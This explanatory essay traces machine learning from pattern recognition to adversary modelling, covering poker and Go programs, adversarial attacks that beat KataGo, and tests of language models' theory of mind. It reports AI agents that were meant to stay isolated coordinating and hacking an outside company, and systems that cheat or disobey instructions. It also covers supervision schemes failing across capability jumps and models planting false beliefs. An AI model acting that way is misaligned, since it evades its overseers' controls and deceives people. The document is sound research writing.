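# How Quickly Machine Learning Could Move from Recognising Patterns to Modelling Adversaries

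## What it means for a machine to model an adversary, and what counts as fast

Adversarial modelling means inferring what an opponent believes, wants and will do, and acting accordingly. People do it when they bargain over a car, bluff at cards or decide which street is safe to leave a bicycle on. Computer scientists have long worked on it under the name "opponent modelling". *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) explains that the name stuck because much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess.

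The machine learning that became famous in the 2010s mostly recognised patterns, such as objects in photographs or words in speech, and engineers usually built each program for one task. How quickly could programs descended from these become agents that model an opponent and plan against it? "Modelling" an opponent can mean several different abilities, and people who disagree about the pace of AI have often turned out to mean different things by "fast".

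### From recognising patterns to pursuing goals

The standard classroom example of a pattern recogniser is a program that reads handwritten digits. A neural network, which is a large web of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them, receives an image and returns ten scores, one for how well the image fits each digit. The connections start with random strengths, so the first answers are guesses. For each training image, the training program compares the scores with the correct label, calculates what small change to each connection would have brought the scores closer to it, and makes that change. The usual training set holds 60,000 images. The best networks misread about 0.2 per cent of new digits, which *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) puts very close to human performance. Such a network has no goal and takes no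 action, and it cannot read the letter K because it has outputs only for digits.

That makes it a narrow system, a program that does one kind of task and cannot carry its skill to another. Narrow systems can still act. Lake and colleagues discuss a network that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, and reached human level or better on 29. Its makers used one design but trained it separately for each game, so the result was 49 narrow systems. Lake and colleagues expected that changing the objects' colour or the goal would ruin its play unless someone retrained it.

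A general agent, by contrast, pursues goals over many steps in settings it wasn't specially built for. It observes, acts and adjusts to the result. To show how far the Atari player was from being a general agent, Lake and colleagues listed odd new goals for the Atari game Frostbite that a person could take up on hearing them, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating the friend beside you by just a little to avoid embarrassing them.

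Generality comes in degrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a blog post, compares a formula that scores prisoners for parole with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. It makes no sense to ask the formula to play chess. AlphaZero's learning procedure mastered Go, chess and shogi, but it could not have learned to design rockets, because it needs a game it can play against itself. The procedure is much more general than the narrow Go player it produced. Asking how widely a given skill applies seems more useful than asking whether a system is "really" general.

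### The burglar and the guard

Suppose a burglar wants to rob a warehouse that one guard patrols at night. He can beat the guard without thinking about him by climbing a ladder to a roof hatch that no patrol could cover, which would work whoever was on duty.

Or he can sit in a parked car for a week and write down when the guard's torch passes the loading door. It passes at twenty past each hour, so he goes in at half past. He can now predict the guard's next move, but only from a timetable. He cannot explain why the guard follows that round, and if the guard's employer changes it, he must start his list again.

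A more thoughtful burglar, who knows that the camera in the east corridor is dead, notices that the guard never goes there and guesses that the guard believes the camera works. He can then predict things that aren't in any timetable. The guard will start checking the corridor once he learns the camera is dead, and a small red light taped to the casing will keep him away. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for this ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to others and reason from them. The reasoning can have several layers, since the guard may be wondering what a burglar would expect him to believe.

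*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) uses the term "adversarial reasoning" for methods by which a computer works out how an enemy sees the situation, what the enemy wants and what the enemy will do next. Kott and Ownby think that game theory can't do this alone and that the field also needs cognitive modelling and control theory, among other disciplines. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent more loosely, as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its general type ("aggressive", for instance) or its goals and plans.

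Each of the burglar's methods has a counterpart in software. Classic chess programs used the minimax rule, which picks the move with the best outcome assuming the opponent always finds the strongest reply. Like the roof hatch, this rule needs no model of the particular opponent. Fictitious play, introduced in 1951, counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats those proportions as the opponent's strategy, much as the burglar treats his timetable. Plan recognition methods try to work back from actions to the goals behind them. This takes more computation, because the number of candidate plans often grows exponentially when actions form complex hierarchies. The extra computation can be worthwhile. According to Albrecht and Stone, researchers saw early on that real players have biases and limits, and that a program that takes these into account can get better results than minimax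 play.

A win, then, is weak evidence that the winner understood the loser, and a run of correct forecasts is only somewhat better. A more informative test is to change the situation and see whether the forecast changes as it should, for example by repairing the camera and telling the guard, or by telling him falsely that it has been repaired. Understanding does not guarantee a win, since a burglar may understand the guard perfectly and still be too slow for the fence. The hardest opponents are those who adapt. Many early methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, but a real adversary may be building its own model.

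Modelling a threat starts with noticing it. Before a guard can anticipate what a burglar will do, he has to work out whether the man in the parked car is a burglar or is just waiting for his wife. A system can notice that another party could harm its aims without being able to anticipate how, and the reverse is also possible. A bank's fraud filter can flag a suspicious payment without forecasting what the thief will try next. A chess program calculates in detail how it could lose, but the rules specify its opponent. Outside games, a system has to identify its opponents itself. Albrecht and Stone think it evident that a general AI, working across domains among people and other agents, would have to reason about the goals, beliefs and decisions of others.

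### Pattern recognition and model building

The modern form of the question comes largely from Lake and colleagues, cognitive scientists who distinguished two views of learning. On the pattern-recognition view, prediction comes first, and learning means discovering which features go with a shared label or reward across many examples. On the model-building view, a learner builds a causal model of the world and uses it to explain what it sees, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. They considered human thought to be fundamentally model building, and the large networks of their day to be closer to pure pattern recognition. They also named ingredients those networks lacked, including intuitive psychology, the understanding, already present in infants, that other people have goals and beliefs.

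Their best illustration involves two agents and a box. Agent A moves towards the box and agent B blocks it. The rule "whoever blocks another is hostile" matches the judgement most people would make. But if the box contains something harmful that A does not know about, B is protecting A. If A knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. A program that relies on surface cues needs a new exception for every variation, whereas one that represents what A wants and knows can derive all the verdicts.

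One way to build such a program is inverse planning. It assumes that agents choose roughly efficient means to their goals, given their beliefs. Run forwards, the assumption predicts actions. Run backwards, by Bayes' rule, it recovers the beliefs and goals that best explain the actions:

P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

In a version of the guard example with made-up numbers, the burglar starts out thinking it equally likely that the east corridor is empty because the guard trusts the camera or because the guard is lazy. He then sees the guard skip the east corridor but walk the equally long west one, which has no camera. If a trusting guard would do this on eight nights in ten and a lazy one on two in ten, seeing it once raises the burglar's estimate of the probability that the guard trusts the camera from 50 to 80 per cent, and seeing it on a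 second night raises it to about 94.

The claim by Lake and colleagues that networks lacked this ability was fairly modest. They observed that nobody had yet applied deep networks to scenarios of this kind, and they thought it unclear whether training in prediction alone could produce a full grasp of agents and goals. They allowed that a network trained on an enormous number of examples might passably imitate an infant's reasoning without learning anything general. They took no position on whether the missing ingredient had to be built in or could be learned from experience.

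The Atari network had about 924 hours of practice at Frostbite, against two for a professional gamer, and scored less than a tenth as well. Later variants reached 96 per cent of the human score, still with far more practice. Lake and colleagues printed a reviewer's objection that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to a new game with years of related experience and the network comes with none. They agreed, and replied that this difference was their point. The comparison has changed now that the leading systems are built from language models, which are networks trained to predict text and which come to a new task having already absorbed a vast amount of written human experience.

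"Today's pattern-recognition systems" is therefore a poor description of the leading systems of 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of them complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023, although they still sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or fail outright. It also describes how OpenAI agents from a group of roughly 1,200, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into an outside company, Hugging Face.

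### Three meanings of "fast"

Most writing about the speed of AI concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classed a takeoff lasting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that the terms for the start and end of this period, human-level AI and superintelligence, are both vague. It also suggests that many people who now expect human-level AI very soon expect its effects on the world to arrive very slowly, so an early start is a poor guide to the speed of what follows.

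Adversarial modelling needs its own endpoints, separate from those for general AI. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in fields such as computer intrusion or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. A system that can outwit a network's defenders is a serious adversary even if it cannot do unrelated work, such as running a hospital.

A change can be fast in three ways. It can take few calendar years, it can jump above the earlier trend, or it can give little warning, meaning that little time passes between a version weak enough to study safely and a version strong enough to do serious harm. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. By this measure, computer chess jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress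 in 2007. Much larger jumps have happened, but they look rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the history of technology, lists ten events with a robust jump of more than a century's progress on at least one measure.

An invented example shows how these differ. Testers set intruder programs against human guards in a simulated warehouse and record how long the best program stays hidden. Warehouse owners would start to worry if it stayed hidden for one hour, and eight hours, a full night shift, would be a disaster.

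Suppose the best program lasts one minute in January 2031, and that time doubles every three months. It passes one hour in July 2032, when the owners start to worry, and eight hours in April 2033, when disaster occurs. The whole change takes a little over two years and follows the same trend throughout, but the owners have only nine months between the first worry and the disaster.

Now suppose the leap comes late. The best program again lasts one minute in January 2031, but it gains only a minute a year, so it lasts eleven minutes in January 2041. A year later, a new training method produces a program that lasts eight hours. The whole process takes eleven years, which is slow by the calendar, but the final jump is equal to 468 years of progress at the earlier rate, and no one-hour program appears first as a warning. A jump can still leave time for warning. If the new method had produced a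 one-hour program and progress had then returned to a minute a year, the jump would still have been large, but the owners would have had 420 years to prepare for an eight-hour program.

Debates about AI takeoff have confused speed with continuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, treats the two as separate but not entirely independent axes. Progress is discontinuous if AI's capability, or its rate of improvement, jumps suddenly, but it can be very fast without a jump. Another post, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, criticises writers who follow the researcher Paul Christiano for using "slow" to mean "smooth". It argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because moderately capable AI is already helping to build better AI along the way, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only near the end. One commenter disagreed, arguing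 that the smooth route could take longer if early improvements do little to speed up later ones, and the definitions alone don't settle which of them is right.

The difference between a short transition and a sharp one matters for some proposals to control advanced AI, in which weaker, better-understood systems supervise slightly stronger ones, step by step. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that this could work even in a very quick transition as long as the steps stay small, but would probably fail across a large jump, because the supervisor would be too far behind the system it supervises. Another commenter on the post about "slow takeoff" proposed replacing the adjectives with a starting point, an end point and an estimate of the time between them.

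## How game-playing programs deal with opponents

Games provide the longest record of machines facing opponents. The results are easy to interpret because the rules are fixed, the score determines who won, and a program can play millions of rounds. They show that a program can play well without understanding its opponent. The best poker programs beat professionals without considering who they were playing. The best Go programs, though far stronger than any human, lost to a program that most amateurs could beat, because that program had an accurate model of its opponents.

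### From past moves to the next move

A very small version of hide-and-seek is enough to show the mechanics. Two players choose action 0 or action 1 at the same moment. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite, so one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, use 50-round matches of this game to test opponent modelling, and they break each round into a chain:

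history of play → forecast of the opponent's next action → best response → action → payoff → longer history

Suppose the seeker has watched ten rounds, and the hider chose action 1 in seven of them. A simple forecasting rule adds one imaginary observation of each action so that a short record never produces certainty. The forecast probability that the hider chooses 1 next is then (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.67. The seeker's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that forecast, which is the hider's more likely action, so the seeker plays 1. If the hider also plays 1, the seeker earns +1 and the record becomes eight out of eleven. The forecast rises to 9/13, or about 0.69, and the seeker uses it to choose its next action.

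Any link can fail while the others hold, and the payoff alone doesn't show which one failed. In this game a poor forecast may not lower the payoff, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead the seeker to the same choice. Xie and colleagues therefore score forecasts separately from payoffs, which mattered when they had language models play the game.

Now suppose that the hider really does choose action 1 with probability 0.7, independently each time. A seeker who always chooses 1 can expect

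0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

per round, or 20 points over 50 rounds. It is tempting to copy the hider's proportions instead and choose 1 in 70 per cent of rounds, but this produces a match only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and earns 8 points. A seeker who flips a fair coin matches half the time whatever the hider does, and so expects 0 against anyone. In general, a seeker who matches in a fraction *c* of the rounds earns 50(2*c* − 1) over a match.

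The seeker gains the 20 points only if the hider doesn't react. A hider who foresees every choice will avoid it every time, so the seeker never matches and does 50 points worse than by flipping the coin. If the hider foresees the seeker's choice in half of the rounds and plays the old 70–30 mixture in the rest, matches fall to 35 per cent, 15 points below the coin. The seeker breaks even with the coin when the hider foresees the choice in two rounds out of seven. If the hider foresees it more often than that, the seeker would do better to ignore the forecast and flip the coin.

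### Predicting the predictor

The number of layers in this kind of reasoning is its order. An order-0 player tracks the other side's tendency, as fictitious play does. An order-1 player assumes that the opponent is such a tracker and works out what the tracker will predict. An order-2 player assumes an order-1 opponent, and so on. With a hider who has mostly chosen action 1 so far, the reasoning runs like this:

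| Order | Player | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seeker | The hider usually picks 1. | 1 |
| 1 | Hider | The seeker has noticed my habit and will pick 1. | 0 |
| 2 | Seeker | The hider expects me to pick 1 and will switch to 0. | 0 |
| 3 | Hider | The seeker expects my switch and will pick 0. | 1 |
| 4 | Seeker | The hider expects me to pick 0 and will go back to 1. | 1 |

The order-4 seeker makes the same choice as the order-0 seeker, and an order-1 hider beats both. Extra depth therefore has no value in itself. A player needs to reason exactly one step further than the actual opponent, which means estimating how deeply that opponent reasons.

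The simulated opponents that Xie and colleagues use model the other player by Bayesian inference. Agents of order 1 and above estimate what a lower-order opponent would have learned so far, and those of higher order also estimate how likely the opponent is to be of each order. The order-0 agent needs 2 numbers to describe its state, the order-1 agent 13 and the order-2 agent 37. Yet each round still reveals only one choice between two actions, and several different explanations of the opponent's thinking may fit the same short history equally well.

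### Playing well without a model of the opponent

The coin-flipping seeker avoids this regress. If both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is the game's equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its user at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The usual measure of a strategy's shortfall is its exploitability, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines as the amount by which a best-responding opponent can beat that value. Exploitability is zero for the coin-flipping strategy and 0.4 per round for the hider who favours action 1.

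The coin-flipper gives up those 20 points in exchange for this safety. In hide-and-seek, an equilibrium player can't profit from anyone. In poker it can, because many mistakes, such as paying to stay in with a hopeless hand, lose chips even when the opponent doesn't know they are habits. A program close to equilibrium can therefore profit steadily from fallible humans while knowing nothing about them individually.

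Regret minimisation is a way to find such strategies by repeated play. After each round, the player works out how much more each action would have earned than the one chosen, and adds this to a running total for that action, called its regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

Suppose the seeker opens with 0 and the hider chooses 1. The seeker lost a point and could have won one, so the regret for action 1 is 2 and the seeker switches to it. But the hider has moved to 0, so the seeker loses again. The regret for action 0 also reaches 2, and the seeker now chooses between the two actions at even odds. When both sides follow the rule for many rounds, their average play approaches equilibrium, although their play may still fluctuate from round to round.

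Poker adds hidden cards and several rounds of betting. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps a separate tally for each situation a player can distinguish from their own cards and the betting so far. It weights each tally by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to bring the game to that point.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this method to build Libratus, which plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game in which a player may bet any amount up to the whole stack. The full game has far too many situations to solve, so Libratus grouped similar hands and bet sizes together and computed a "blueprint" strategy for the smaller game. During a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Overnight it filled in missing branches of the blueprint, starting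 with the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. This was the closest it came to studying them, and the purpose was to close gaps in its own play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), a large margin by professional standards.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker. With more than two players, following one's part of an equilibrium no longer guarantees against losing on average, because the others may be following parts of different equilibria. Pluribus learned its blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single 64-core server. In live play it searched a limited number of moves ahead, and allowed for opponents who might then follow the blueprint or a version of it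 biased towards folding, calling or raising. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won an estimated 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

Pluribus estimated which cards its opponents held, assuming that they played much as it would, and did not adjust for an individual's habits. Bluffing is therefore poor evidence of what a psychologist would call theory of mind, since two poker programs bluffed at a superhuman level with almost none of it.

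### Games in which the other players matter

Equilibrium methods are much less help in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need allies to get far, but they negotiate in private, nothing enforces their promises, and they reveal their moves simultaneously. A program that has only played copies of itself may settle into conventions that no human shares, and human players have no reason to trust it.

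Meta's program Cicero (2022) therefore had to predict people. It first used records of human games to forecast every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far. A planning algorithm then adjusted these forecasts by assuming that players seek gains but stay close to the way humans usually play. Cicero chose orders that responded well to the adjusted forecasts. Its language model wrote messages to fit both those orders and the orders from the recipient that would help Cicero, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

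Of the programs here, Cicero comes closest to using history to forecast what human opponents will do and then choosing the best response. But its makers assembled the parts by hand for one game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Cicero as a language model joined to a separate strategic planner, and groups it with systems that aim to win within one game's rules.

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a hide-and-seek experiment that raised a different possibility, that competition alone might generate sophisticated strategy. The game took place in a simulated physical arena with movable boxes, walls and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, seekers earned it when they could see a hider, and neither side earned any for using objects. The seekers could not move at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

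At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. Then the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to push ramps against the barricades and climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach beforehand. Later the seekers found that they could move a box while standing on it, an unplanned quirk of the simulator. The hiders responded by locking every box before the chase began.

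A hider that locks away a ramp before any seeker can move may be anticipating the seekers, much as the burglar anticipates the guard. A simpler explanation is that it acquired a good habit in training without representing what the seekers would do. Reaching the ramp-locking stage took about 132 million games, in which hiders that happened to leave ramps lying around lost more often. Baker and colleagues didn't run a test equivalent to repairing the camera and telling the guard, so the result fits both explanations. It does show that self-play can keep producing new strategies for a long time, and that each one can take over fairly abruptly after a long stretch of apparently settled play.

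### How to beat a superhuman Go program

An idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. One might therefore expect a program that became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself to be very hard to trick. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes the opponent will play as the program would. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program whose search instead used KataGo's network to predict the moves on KataGo's turns. The attacker had no access to the network's internal connections, but it could query the network in any position. It therefore had an almost exact copy of its opponent to plan against, a much better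 guide than the seeker's ten rounds of history.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game under the rules in force while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Against a version of KataGo that searched only eight positions per move, the attacker won 15 per cent of games when it modelled KataGo as playing without search, and 88 per cent when it simulated KataGo's search as well.

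Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, and 72 per cent of 50 games at a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

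Both attackers played Go poorly in general and lost to amateurs. Their skill was specific to KataGo and its relatives. The ring attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it was still predicting KataGo's moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. He also beat Leela Zero. Researchers at DeepMind independently exploited a replica of AlphaZero, so this kind of vulnerability is not unique to KataGo.

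KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved versions and tried two further defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was to blame. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so the design was not to blame. The result below against the December 2023 version at its deepest search comes from *Beyond the Board*, by the safety research group FAR.AI.

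| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
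| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, further positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences made KataGo almost immune to the exact attacks in its training data, and made new attacks against heavy search less reliable and harder to develop. But KataGo did not learn the general idea behind the attacks. To a human, the rings in these games are minor variations on one theme, and a novice can learn to deal with them in a few minutes, yet KataGo had to learn each variation separately. With the network type ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent with the same strength and the same blind spots never exploits them.

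Researchers disagree about how much this reveals about other systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay also from FAR.AI, argues that superhuman skill doesn't bring resistance to a determined adversary, and puts the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20 per cent. It also raises the strongest objection to its argument, that these failures may show that present systems are less competent than they look, and may fade as the systems improve. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they had chosen Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack, since Go programs train solely to beat an opponent.

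### How quickly the skill came, and how little of it travelled

Programs learned individual games quickly. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman, after the equivalent of 513 days of computation on one graphics processor, or less than three weeks on thirty. Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy in eight days. The hide-and-seek agents reached the ramp-locking stage after 34 hours of training.

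Moving from one game to the next was the slow part. Pluribus was published two and a half years after Libratus's match, although both programs play forms of poker and came from the same two researchers. For each new game, people had to write the simulator, choose the reward and often redesign the algorithm, and training restarted almost from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents were a partial exception. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks involving memory and object handling, and on three they learned faster and ended up better than agents that started fresh, though not by much.

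Learning one opponent's weaknesses can take much less computation than mastering the field in which that opponent excels. The passing trick took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, and even the ring attack, which beat KataGo at full strength, took about 14 per cent. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it daily, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their program found them.

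Language models can take up a new game from a written description of its rules, which changes the problem of moving between games. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, 2026) tested four models by giving them the formal rules of many games and asking them to list the legal moves and work out the position one or more steps ahead. Three of the four, all from 2025 or earlier, generally did well, though accuracy dropped as the number of steps grew and the models sometimes made up rules. Playing a game well takes more than simulating it, but KataGo and Pluribus could not even simulate a game they weren't designed for.

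Several research groups have since asked whether self-play could improve a language model's general reasoning. Liu and colleagues had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, with win or loss as the only reward. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 per cent to 44.5. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent also brought smaller gains. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it was learning the opponent's particular weaknesses.

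Much of that ten-point improvement probably came from drawing out abilities that ordinary training would have drawn out anyway. Qwen3-4B-Base is a raw text predictor that hasn't had the usual training to follow instructions and reason. A model already trained extensively in reasoning gained 1.4 points from the same self-play, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.0. In the games, the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen, with none of this self-play, won 57.6 per cent on average against a fixed opponent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the model trained on all three games.

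By 2026 researchers were studying the difficulty of transfer in its own right. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a model rewarded only at the end of a game learns tricks specific to that game. It proposes giving extra weight to games in which the model's written reasoning would also apply elsewhere, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, trained models on a variety of games instead. They had one language model write new games within fixed templates and a second model rebuild each game from its description. They discarded any game on which the two versions disagreed, which left 26 new games. A larger "teacher" model played the whole collection against itself, and smaller models first learned from its recorded reasoning and then played against themselves. On 13 sets of reasoning questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.5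 per cent before this training, 62.5 per cent after learning from the teacher and 64.9 per cent after self-play.

Across four models, the self-play stage added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so most of the benefit came from the teacher. The teacher's lessons also didn't depend heavily on games. When the same teacher worked through ordinary reasoning problems instead, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8, and another model, Mistral-Nemo, learned considerably more from those problems than from the games. Using a wider variety of games did help. With the amount of training data held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

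These scores measure mathematics, general knowledge, logic and the tracking of objects, but not whether a model has become better at anticipating an opponent, the skill one would most expect competitive games to teach. The closest evidence comes from three games that Liu and colleagues' models had not trained on. In one, Truth and Deception, the model trained on all three training games won 84.0 per cent of the time against a fixed opponent, while the standard instruction-tuned version won 75.5 per cent.

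## How well language models infer what others believe and intend

Language models now reason well about another party when they are told what that party knows or believes, but they do much worse when they have to find this out themselves, as they usually must with an adversary. Researchers were slow to notice this difference because they began with a test that psychologists had designed for children, which supplies all the information needed to answer it.

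### Sally and her marble

In one test of whether children can infer what others believe, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used the version with Sally and Anne in 1985. Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally.

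*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers gave such stories to language models in writing. Michal Kosinski and others found that models could answer the standard versions correctly. Tomer Ullman then found that trivial changes to the stories could make them answer wrongly. If the box is made of glass, for example, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in, but a model trained on many retellings of the usual story may still answer "the basket". In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broader set of tests, and large collections of such tests have since become common benchmarks.

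Even a correct answer to an unfamiliar story may not show that the test-taker understands belief. Moore and colleagues point out that someone with no notion of belief could pass by following the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". The test-taker also never has to act on what they infer about the character.

### Planting a belief

A burglar who tapes a red light to a dead camera decides what the guard should believe, then arranges the corridor so that the guard will believe it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could influence beliefs in this way, through actions rather than conversation.

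In the task, a model receives a list of goals and can move characters and objects between rooms. Characters see everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing elsewhere. One example has three goals: Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, Olivia should be in the cafeteria, and the laptop should actually be in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about another's beliefs, or require several such combinations of goals to hold at once.

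Slater and colleagues generated 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), which made 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt. For comparison, Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story in which the goals came true, and asked the models questions about it like those in the Sally-Anne test. A model passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly.

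The table shows pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the counts that Slater and colleagues published.

| | Answering questions about the story | Producing the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Human participants | not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
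| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. The three models in the middle of the table answered questions about as well as GPT-5 or slightly better, but when they had to act to produce the same beliefs, they succeeded only a third to a half of the time. A test using only questions would have ranked all four roughly equal. GPT-5 showed no clear gap between the two formats, and on 74 tasks it succeeded by acting after failing the questions. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting.

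False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones, for people as well as models. A model can give Olivia a true belief by letting her see something, but to give her a false one it must also keep her from seeing what happens next. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because deceptive goals are more dangerous, but they add that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

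They also found that GPT-5's performance varied more than people's across the five settings, although the logic of the tasks was the same in each. Its pass rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with about two for people. I doubt that difference means much, because with 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of around four points. The pooled results of all six models are better evidence that the setting matters. The models did somewhat better in the hotel and somewhat worse at the wedding.

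The gap between older and newer models is far too large to be due to chance. The two Haiku models date from 2024 and the other four from 2025, but Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the comparison mixes age with size. An older large model might have scored well above zero. The human score is a modest standard. The participants had passed two practice tasks, but they were members of the public earning about £9 an hour, and people with relevant expertise or more at stake might do better.

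### Using a belief and finding it out

The characters in these tasks believed exactly what they had seen, and the model had arranged what they saw, so nothing about their minds was hidden from it. Xie and colleagues removed this advantage in the hide-and-seek game described earlier, in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice.

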